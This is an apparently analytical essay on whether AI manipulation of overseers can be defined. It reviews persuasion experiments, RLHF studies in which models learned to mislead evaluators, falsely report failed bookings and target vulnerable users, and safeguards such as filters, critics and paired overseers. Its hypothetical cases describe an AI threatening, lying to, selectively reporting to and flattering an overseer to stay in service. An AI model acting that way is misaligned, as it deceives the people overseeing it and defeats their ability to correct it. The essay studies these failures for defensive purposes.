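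A path-specific score can express this distinction. Suppose an overseer reads a system's report and a colleague then tests her on the facts. The system earns points for her test result and for staying in service. A clear report earns 8 points for her understanding and none for staying in service, because she withdraws the system. A slanted report earns 5 for her understanding and 6 for staying in service, so it scores higher overall, by 11 to 8. If the score ignores effects that come through her decision to keep or withdraw the system, the clear report scores higher, by 8 to 5. The system is still scored on her understanding, so Byrnes's objection does not rule out every division of this kind.

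The reply depends heavily on who decides what counts as understanding. If the colleague's questions cover only the twenty passes, an overseer can get full marks without knowing about the ten failures. If the system sets the questions, it may count agreement as understanding. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and may not be able to tell that he differs from a good teacher. Byrnes notes that people who become skilled at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. A system that aims to teach could likewise describe its own persuasion in flattering terms.

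Understanding also settles the verdict more fully on some subjects than on others. Someone can understand every argument about a tax and still vote either way, but an overseer who understands that the system failed a test of whether it will shut down on command has little left to decide. Aiming at her understanding then predictably produces a particular verdict, but it is still different from aiming at the verdict. A system that aimed at the verdict would stop explaining as soon as she reached it, even if she reached it for the wrong reason.

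Another commenter would let an AI system influence people's beliefs only in certain permitted ways, usually without considering later consequences. For example, a system that helps its developers write the rules for its own behaviour could explain the considerations they ask about, but should not frame the discussion to get the rules it prefers. If it thinks a rule will turn out badly, it should leave a note with its reasons. This lets people inspect the system's aim, but makes it somewhat less useful, because a system that ignores consequences may miss what its listeners most need to hear.

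A commenter suggested another test, which asks whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants a world of pink ponies will persuade everyone to want them, including people who hate horses, whereas good advice leads different people to different choices. This test seems right for choices about how to live, but it suits facts less well, since a good teacher convinces nearly the whole class of the same theorem. The commenter accepted that good advice should sometimes lead people to the same answer.

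For factual reports, it would make more sense to vary the facts than the listener. Engineers could give the system in case 4 altered logs, some with ten failures and some with none, and see whether its report changes, as an honest system's would, or always lists twenty passes. But they can do this only when they already know what a correct report would contain, and Byrnes wants AI systems to explain things that nobody has yet worked out.

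## Is there a general definition to be found?

Tests based on a baseline or on the influencer's aim work in some cases and fail in others. After reviewing many such proposals in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes suspects that no general definition of manipulation exists, or at least none that would help engineers. He thinks the everyday concept of manipulation belongs to a faulty ontology, or set of concepts for dividing up the world.

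Byrnes was looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that still holds when something optimises hard against it. The definition of a prime number is an example, because a computer will never find a number that meets it but isn't prime, however long it searches. "Making no false statements" is not a True Name for honesty, as the selective report in case 4 shows.

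Byrnes wants such a definition because of the kind of AI system he hopes to make safe. It would have goals for the future, such as making people happy, and something like a conscience, which would make it respect people's wishes and social norms. He worries that the goals would eventually prevail over the conscience. A system that wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might never break a norm, but its conversations with people could slowly shift the norms until nobody objected to the plan. A firm definition of manipulation might prevent that.

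### Tracing an action back to someone's will

Byrnes's argument starts with how people think about choice. People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, so that a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. He thinks they do the same with surprise. Because animals and other people keep surprising them, they come to see an unpredictable force inside each one. If the unpredictable movements reliably lead to some result, they say the creature wants it. Someone watching a man drink coffee can predict that he will take a sip, but not every movement of his hand.

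People apply this picture to themselves too. They feel that a self inside them wants things and starts their actions, and that nothing causes its wants. Finding a cause therefore seems to take away some of their freedom. Byrnes says he might feel partly like a puppet of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases.

On this view, a person is manipulated when the causes of her action trace back to someone else's will. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the press through Ahmed to Bob and regard Ahmed as Bob's instrument. They assign responsibility in much the same way, so a person who tricks someone into robbing a bank is at least partly to blame for the robbery. In case 3, the overseer keeps the system in service, but the decision seems to belong to the system that lied to her.

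The tracing stops at a will only because people imagine that a will has no causes. But Ahmed's wishes have causes, such as his upbringing and hormones, and so do Bob's. Byrnes concludes that the picture does not match anything in the world. He adds that it is partly peculiar to mainstream Western culture, though he doubts that the alternatives he knows of would help.

One commenter objected that some events may really have no determining cause, as quantum physics seems to allow. Byrnes had already answered this in a footnote to earlier work, arguing that people aren't detecting physical randomness when they see a will. A Geiger counter feels like a mere mechanism even though its clicks are unpredictable, while Homer Simpson seems to have a will even in a repeat episode, where he is completely predictable.

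### What a good model of people would do to the concept

Byrnes expects AI systems that understand people very well to end up with mostly true beliefs and with concepts that match the world. They would see that people's decisions, and even their deepest desires, depend on circumstances that the systems can change. He compares their position to that of someone balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't ask whether they are letting the rocks be themselves. If an AI system could predict what the overseer would want after reading each possible report, it might find no report that left the decision to her. Its motive to avoid manipulation would then be tied to a concept that no longer guided its plans.

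Byrnes raises an obvious objection to his own argument. People use the faulty picture all the time, and many of them are reliably helpful. An early AI system might pick up the same picture and do a lot of useful work with it. Intuitive errors are also often harmless. The moon seems to follow a person who walks at night, but a NASA engineer with that impression can still plan a lunar flight, because she calculates with physics and ignores the impression. Byrnes worries that a sophisticated AI system might likewise plan with its accurate model of people and ignore the intuitive model that the idea of manipulation came from.

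He also considers whether the concept could still be useful to observers with limited knowledge, as temperature is to people who cannot track every molecule. Under Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", something is an agent if an observer can predict its ends more easily than its means, as with the man and his coffee. Byrnes replies that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then made ingenious plans to produce them, would still be an agent in this sense. The definition may help identify agents, but it does not show whether anyone has tampered with what they want.

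### Counsel and manipulation as praise and blame

Byrnes adds that people often call the same conduct "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they approve of it. An overseer whose colleague talks her out of a decision may call it counsel if she likes the conversation and manipulation if she does not. Byrnes thinks this fits the free-will picture, because people tend to regard motives they are happy with as their own and unwelcome ones as urges that interfere with their will. He specifies that the approval should come beforehand, since a successfully brainwashed person is glad of the brainwashing afterwards.

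If the words worked only in this way, a ban on manipulation would restrain very little, because an AI system could describe all its own persuasion as advice.

But the words express more than approval. In case 4, where the report leaves out ten failed tests, the overseer may call it good advice until she sees the full record. She would then change her mind because of a fact about how the report misled her. She might still complain about the report even if she was glad she had kept the system.

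### Would the parts of a mind need the concept?

Wentworth replied with the best argument he knew for the existence of a True Name. He assumed that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones and handing each to a part of itself. Suppose one part of a mind plans the shopping for a dinner and another plans the cooking. The shopping part might do better if it took over the cooking part and made it plan the shopping too. A mind whose parts did this all the time could not solve complicated problems, so any capable mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guessed, more speculatively, that different minds would do this in the same way. He called his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it suggests that a solution exists without describing it.

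Byrnes doubted that the brain has such separate parts. In his example, someone wants to wear a wet wool sweater in ten minutes, but the only quick way to dry it is in a dryer, which would shrink it. While they think about how to dry it, they still have in the back of their mind that they want to look nice, so they reject the dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get absorbed in a smaller task and lose sight of its purpose. Byrnes accepted this, but said that they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

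Another commenter argued that Wentworth's point does not require separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but they don't seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. The commenter saw a need to explain what stops even a mind that works on one problem at a time from treating its later self that way.

However, the explanation may not involve a concept of manipulation. One suggestion in the thread is that a mind gives each part a simplified problem with few options. A part that plans a trip can consider "turn left at the light", but "brainwash myself" is not on its list. This would protect the rest of the mind without any definition of manipulation. An AI system that talks to an overseer cannot be limited to such a short list, because it has to be able to say almost anything.

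The parts of a mind also have an easier problem than the overseer. The cooking part has a definite task, and a takeover would replace that task with another. The overseer is still working out what she values, partly through conversation. Byrnes makes a similar point about AI systems that might learn to protect themselves from manipulation. A system that wants paperclips will resist any change to that goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation care about how they come to discover their goals, which is harder to define. Wentworth's argument makes it plausible that capable minds contain some protection against internal takeover, but an overseer may need a different kind.

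### Describing deception without uncaused choices

Other commenters accepted that everyday talk about free will is confused but denied that manipulation depends on it. One described deception between two parties, A and H, who each have preferences. A communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. This description does not require H's choices to be uncaused, and it fits cases 3 and 4 well.

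Wanting can be described in a similar way. In control theory, the mathematical study of systems that regulate something, a thermostat controls a room's temperature if it acts to reduce the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature. We can then ask what caused it to do so. A commenter who made this point about control in general thought that much of our ordinary way of speaking could be rescued with a little work.

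Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday concept can coexist with a precise one that captures much of it, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the two are "really" the same. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who published a defence in 1984 of compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if their choices have causes. In a new preface in 2015, Dennett wondered whether he should have recommended dropping the term "free will". Byrnes also said he had discussed free will partly to make readers open to the possibility that manipulation has no True Name. He thinks people can be sure that socks exist without a mathematical definition of a sock, but should not be so sure about manipulation.

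On deception, the commenters seem to have the stronger argument. A doctor knows that every death has physical causes and can still tell poisoning from old age. Similarly, a system that could predict the overseer perfectly could work out whether different test results would have changed her belief about the tests. Understanding her better would make this easier. Byrnes shows that a system might not care about the difference, but not that the difference disappears.

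His argument is stronger for changes in what people want. The description of A and H takes H's preferences as given. Weeks of flattery could make the overseer care more about the system's company than about its test record, even if she has no false beliefs. Keeping it in service would then satisfy both her preferences and the system's.

One commenter proposed a standard based on evolutionary fitness, under which persuasion is counsel if it benefits the listener and manipulation if it harms her and benefits the persuader. This standard doesn't depend on uncaused choices and gives fairly definite answers, but some of them are wrong. An honest request for a kidney would be manipulation if donating left the donor with fewer descendants and the recipient with more. A forged safety certificate would be counsel if the program it described happened to be safe and useful to the overseer.

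### Extrapolated wishes

Some alignment researchers use the term coherent extrapolated volition for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. The commenter habryka wrote that Byrnes's post had helped him connect the need for something like this in a good future with the difficulty of defining manipulation. Another commenter used the concept to distinguish helping a person from manipulating her, based on whether the influence fits her extrapolated wishes.

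Like Byrnes on ideal reflection, the same commenter doubted that people's contradictory desires would extrapolate to anything coherent. Another participant imagined a busload of strangers on a short trip through Italy with a translator who can read their minds. Even with perfect knowledge of the passengers, the translator could not discover the one true itinerary, because there isn't one, so where they go will depend partly on the translator's preferences.

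Present consent is a more practical guide, and one commenter thought it clearly settled cases such as therapy and life coaching. The reply was that the number of people who choose a therapist or coach and later feel manipulated is "not almost zero", even excluding organisations most people would call cults.

A more ambitious answer is to combine the wishes a person would have in many possible futures, excluding those in which something had corrupted her. This definition is circular, because her values would determine which futures count and those futures would help determine her values. The commenter who proposed it accepted the circularity and hoped that it would still settle on a stable answer. Some circular definitions do, such as x = 1 + x/2, which only x = 2 satisfies. But x = x² has two solutions, 0 and 1, and there is no basis in the equation for choosing between them. If human values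 also allow more than one stable answer, an AI system could lead the overseer to any of them and claim that her extrapolated wishes supported it.

### None exists, none is known or none is needed

Three conclusions are easy to confuse in this dispute: that no True Name for manipulation exists, that nobody has found one yet, and that nobody needs one because human judgement is good enough.

Byrnes's review of failed proposals supports the claim that nobody has found a general definition of manipulation. It is weaker evidence that none exists. People calculated for thousands of years before Alan Turing gave a precise definition of computation in 1936, but biologists looked for a life force for a long time and eventually dropped the idea. The free-will argument is a reason to expect the search for a definition of manipulation to fail as the search for a life force did, and Wentworth's argument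 is a reason to expect it to succeed. Neither argument settles the matter, and Byrnes calls his conclusion a current guess.

If no definition exists, engineers could try to build systems that are bad at manipulation, such as one that is brilliant at engineering but clueless about people. Byrnes doubts that this would last, because he expects a sufficiently capable system to eventually learn to understand people anyway.

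### Avoiding manipulation by the user's own standards

A commenter who agreed with Byrnes that no sharp line exists made the most developed case for doing without a definition. The commenter proposed building an AI system that follows instructions, telling it not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and asking it to report borderline cases. The user could then rule on each case, and the system would learn where she draws the line. The commenter claimed that this would produce a future people would like a great deal, though not necessarily the best possible one.

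A critic replied with the example of a system whose goal is a world full of pink ponies. It would look for whatever influence produced the most ponies without the user recognising it as manipulation. An outside observer would expect severe manipulation, but the user would never object. The defender answered that an honest system would have to disclose its preference for ponies and that it was presenting the future in ways that favoured them, and the user could then tell it to stop.

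The critic said they would switch such a system off, which gives the system a reason to prevent that conversation. It could steer the user away from asking, arrange for someone else to ask, or commit itself in advance to a milder plan so that an honest answer would sound less alarming. The defender thought this misdescribed the system, because a system that really wanted to avoid manipulating the user would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation, and would have to fool itself to escape detection.

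They disagree about what the instruction does inside the system. If the instruction only filters out plans that the user would object to, the system will keep searching for plans that pass the filter, and a better search will find more of them. If the instruction is the system's strongest motive, the system has no rival goal that would give it a reason to search for such plans. The defender admitted that it is difficult to train this motive into a system, but thought it easier with a system that follows instructions than with one that pursues its own idea of what is good for people.

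Even a sincere system would have to know which of the user's standards to apply, since they can change. Suppose an overseer objects only when a report is at least 5 points more slanted than the last one she accepted, on a scale that starts at 0. A system that adds 4 points a week never prompts an objection, and after ten weeks its reports are at 40. By her original standard, she would have objected in the second week, when they reached 8. Holding the system to that standard would stop the drift but preserve her early mistakes.

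Byrnes has the same worry about any AI system that learns what is good from human judgement, because the system may gradually change the judgement it is learning from. One commenter suggested that the system evaluate whole sequences of events, so that it could notice a pattern that no single step reveals. Byrnes thought that the conscientious side of a system might or might not notice such a pattern and vote against it, and said he was stuck on the question.

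The critic's example becomes more realistic if the ponies are replaced, as the critic suggested, with a person who gives positive feedback, because present training methods will probably leave a system with some desire for approval. The system in case 4 would then want a favorable verdict from the overseer, and she would be relying on it to tell her which of its own omissions she might object to.

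## How should AI systems communicate with the people who oversee them?

An overseer must read an AI system's reports to do her job, but those reports may change the judgement she needs to correct the system. Test logs help because she can read them without asking the system. Some of its work, however, may be too long or difficult for one person to check, and she then needs an explanation, often from the system itself.

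How much protection she needs depends on how far words alone can move people, which researchers have now measured on a large scale.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and then rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between participants who talked with a persuader and the control group.

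The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for another eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

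| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | The AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows. The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the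 group of persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of their own £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely.

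Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered the follow-up survey. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the extra giving had also disappeared.

An overseer differs from these participants because she can look things up, she may lose her job if she is wrong, and a question about a failed test has a correct answer, whereas a question about tax policy may not have one. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But the participants talked to a stranger for 15 minutes, and an overseer may work with the same system for months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The researchers list people who audit AI systems among the possible targets of persuasion by a system with aims of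 its own.

### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

Even if information is what persuades, an earlier and larger set of experiments suggests that the most persuasive system may not be the most informative. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

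The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models in the study. When it was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

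That version also made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. By rough arithmetic, each participant read about 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims when it was given that instruction, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims when it wasn't.

Models also became less accurate when nobody had asked them to lie. In one test, a second model compared at least a dozen candidate replies and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasiveness. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be more a by-product of making many claims than a tactic.

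For an overseer, a by-product can be as harmful as a tactic, because readers are bad at noticing it. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So an overseer's impression that the system in case 3 is being honest with her is very weak evidence that it passed the test.

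### When training rewards approval

A developer may train a model to persuade people without ever asking it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards answers for looking right, even when they are wrong.

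In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. One model answered questions about long stories and another wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher after the training, although the output was barely more often correct. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The trained question-answering model invented quotations or selected only those that supported its answer, and the trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

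Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that during training the model saw only a short opening piece of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings did not see the story at all. Training could therefore teach the first model little except how to sound right, because it usually could not find the right answer and the rating model could not recognise it.

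Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and the full stories, and the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Even with the shortened stories, its accuracy did not fall, though it learned very little. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction suggests that how far a system learns to mislead depends on whether the person or program scoring it has the facts.

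*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the kind of misleading statement in case 4. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, Marketplace, the model paltered much more often, misleading people with true statements. It also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

Ratings from a system's own users may be riskier than ratings from paid evaluators, because the system can learn about the user during the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. After a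 few rounds of training, the model often said the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot for help with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them rated a reply highly if it encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language detected almost nothing. Similarly, a system could treat 98 overseers properly and mislead the two who reward it for misleading them, and its average score would still look excellent.

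Other AI models played the users, so the experiments show what training can teach a system if some people rate badly, but not how many people do. They also don't show the slow flattery of case 5. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the method was too unstable to make the models noticeably more manipulative than shorter conversations did.

Tests of the influencer's aim call for caution, because when the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, they almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. An overseer who read that reasoning would find kind intentions in it, regardless of what the training had rewarded.

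### Which safeguards would stop which messages?

The table gives a plausible verdict on several safeguards, taking each one alone and assuming that it works as its designers intend.

| Safeguard | 2. Threat | 3. False report | 4. Misleading selection | 5. Weeks of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | No |
| Short messages and sessions | No | No | No | Partly |
| Rewording by another model | No | No | No | Partly |
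| Written rules against threats and manipulation | If obeyed | If obeyed | If obeyed | If obeyed |
| A filter that checks each message | Probably | Only with the test log | Only with the test log | Only with the earlier messages |
| A critic that argues against the system | No | With the test log | With the test log | Partly |
| One person talks to the system and another decides | Partly | No | No | Probably |

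### Narrowing the channel

The first three safeguards restrict the form of what reaches the overseer, but not its content. They are modest variants of the sensory-channel rule and, like it, are easy to apply. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a post on an internet forum, collects many of them. It proposes that the people who first talk to a new model use only text, and that developers introduce images, sound and video later, in that order. Each person would send less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after an hour. A weaker model would reword whatever the new model wrote. Nobody has published tests of these proposals as a package.

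Restricting AI systems to text rules out flashing lights and a warm voice, but all four improper messages still work in writing, and the persuasion experiments used only text.

There is better evidence for limits on length and speed. Holding the AI to human-length messages at human speed cut its persuasive effect by about 30%. It was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and few people would want a champion debater arguing for a system's approval. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a single 200-word message by the same model. An overseer who received only written reports would therefore probably be harder to sway, but she could not ask the system what a puzzling result meant.

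Short reports also give a system a good excuse for leaving things out. In case 4, an overseer who allowed only fifty words could hardly object that the report omitted some of the forty results. The overseer can fix this by specifying what the report must contain. "Of forty tests, thirty passed and ten failed" is short and complete. If every report had to state the number of failures, a system could hide them only by writing a false number, which a colleague could compare with the log. This turns the hard problem of case 4 into the easier one of case 3, though only for facts that someone thought to require.

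Rewording an AI system's messages gives the overseer only limited protection. A faithful paraphrase preserves a threat, and if the original reports twenty passes and omits ten failures, the paraphrase omits them too. Rewording can remove the compliments in case 5, and the forum post also proposes having a model reword the overseer's messages so that the system learns less about her. But the experiments suggest that claims matter more than charm in persuading people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, the AI's remaining lead over human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. A rewriter that kept all the claims would therefore probably keep much of the persuasive force.

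The post proposes testing such measures by training a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker model that stands in for a person. It acknowledges that the strong model might just find odd inputs that confuse the weaker model but would not affect a person.

A rule could also require an overseer to wait before acting on a persuasive report. Since the AI's effect shrank so much over several months, she might decide better after a delay, much as the Californian judges thought Odorizzi should have had a night to consider. How long she should wait is unclear. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, and an unsafe system should not stay in service that long. Waiting also doesn't help in case 5 if the system keeps praising her.

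### Rules about content and method

Developers can also tell a system what it may not do. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both rule out manipulating people. Rules in ordinary language can directly prohibit threats, misleading emphasis and flattery, which limits on length or format cannot do. But people disagree about what counts as manipulation, so they can also disagree about what the rules forbid. The developer also has to get the system to follow the rules.

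El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose examining the psychological mechanisms by which an AI system persuades. They argue that earlier safeguards focused too much on bad outcomes and too little on the process. A check on outcomes, like the EU ban with its condition of significant harm, would miss flattery that led an overseer to keep a safe system, but a check on the process could catch it.

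They also explain why AI systems need more attention than a printed advertisement. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and spread its influence over a long relationship in steps too small to notice. Hardly any of these conversations reach a human reviewer. The safeguards they suggest include instructing a model to recognise manipulative text, training a classifier to do so, and examining what happens inside the model that wrote it. They deliberately leave out physical coercion and treat coercive abilities in AI as largely hypothetical, so their approach would need another rule for the threat in case 2.

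An explicit threat is probably the easiest of the four messages for a filter to recognise, because everything that makes it wrong is in the text. The filter needs the test log to recognise a false report. In case 5 it needs the earlier messages, because no single compliment is improper.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model as a filter during training, to remove harmful conversations before the system could learn from them. They tested several versions, including one that judged conversations by a written list of principles. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the system from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A filter that looks for harmful statements may well miss this, because discouraging a trip is not a lie and a friend might do it for good reasons.

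Mixing in examples of good behaviour did not help much either. Even when they made up three quarters of the training data, the chatbot that gave advice about drugs stayed almost as harmful. It did score better on standard safety tests, which is worse than no improvement because it could mislead anyone who relies on those tests.

In both cases, the system was rewarded for behavior that the rule prohibited. Path-specific objectives are meant to remove the reward for influencing people, and giving raters better information would reduce the reward for misleading them. Written rules are still worth having, because developers need to state what the rewards should encourage and what the tests should check. But the rules are weak evidence that a particular system will not mislead its overseer.

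### Adding a second voice

An overseer who cannot find the flaw in a report could ask another AI system to look for it. In what AI researchers call a debate, one system makes a case, another argues against it, and a judge decides which has won. The judge only has to follow the argument, which may be easier than finding the flaw alone.

Adding a critic is meant to make honesty the better strategy for a system trained for approval. Suppose that in case 4 the overseer approves the selective report nine times in ten and the full record six times in ten. The system will learn to send the selective report. Now add a critic that has the log and is rewarded when the overseer withholds approval. The critic mentions the ten failures, and the overseer approves the selective report only two times in ten. The full record already includes those failures, so the overseer still approves it six times in ten,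 and the system does better by sending it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training works this way in practice. A Google model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. The researchers kept the right answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge was being fooled. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

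They then added a critic, which was the same model in the opposite role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. With this arrangement, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy no longer collapsed:

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
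| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. More importantly, the accuracy lasted. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot stop training at that point. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for that.

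The critic could also cheat. In early trials without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. This resembles what happened to the people who faced 37 claims in 15 minutes. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but sometimes kept the critic from explaining a subtle point properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrain it.

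The judge in these experiments was a machine, and the problems had definite answers. Results with other set-ups are mixed, according to the paper's review of earlier work. The first experiments with human debaters and human judges did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Later ones worked when skilled humans debated but not when GPT-4 did. Another team trained models on mathematics in 2026 and found that accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with baseless objections.

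Debate is most promising for an overseer in cases 3 and 4, where a log contains the fact the overseer needs to find. The critic must be able to read that log, as a human adviser would have to.

Debate does little about the threat in case 2, because the overseer already understands it and an argument can't make her medical records less sensitive. In case 5, the critic can list the failed tests and point out the flattery, but, like legal advice, this helps more with ignorance than with dependence. A stranger who criticises a pleasant colleague can also seem merely hostile.

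A second person would help more in both of these cases. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* has people always talk to a new model in pairs, with one of them approving each of its answers before the other sees it. The people who talk to it also have no power over the company's other systems. For an overseer, this would mean that one person asks the questions and a colleague who has never spoken to the system decides whether it stays in service. The system would then gain much less by flattering the questioner. Threatening her would also gain it much less, unless it held the colleague's data too. If the colleague learns about the system only from a friend who has enjoyed talking to it for ten weeks, the flattery may still influence her indirectly, so she should also read the log.
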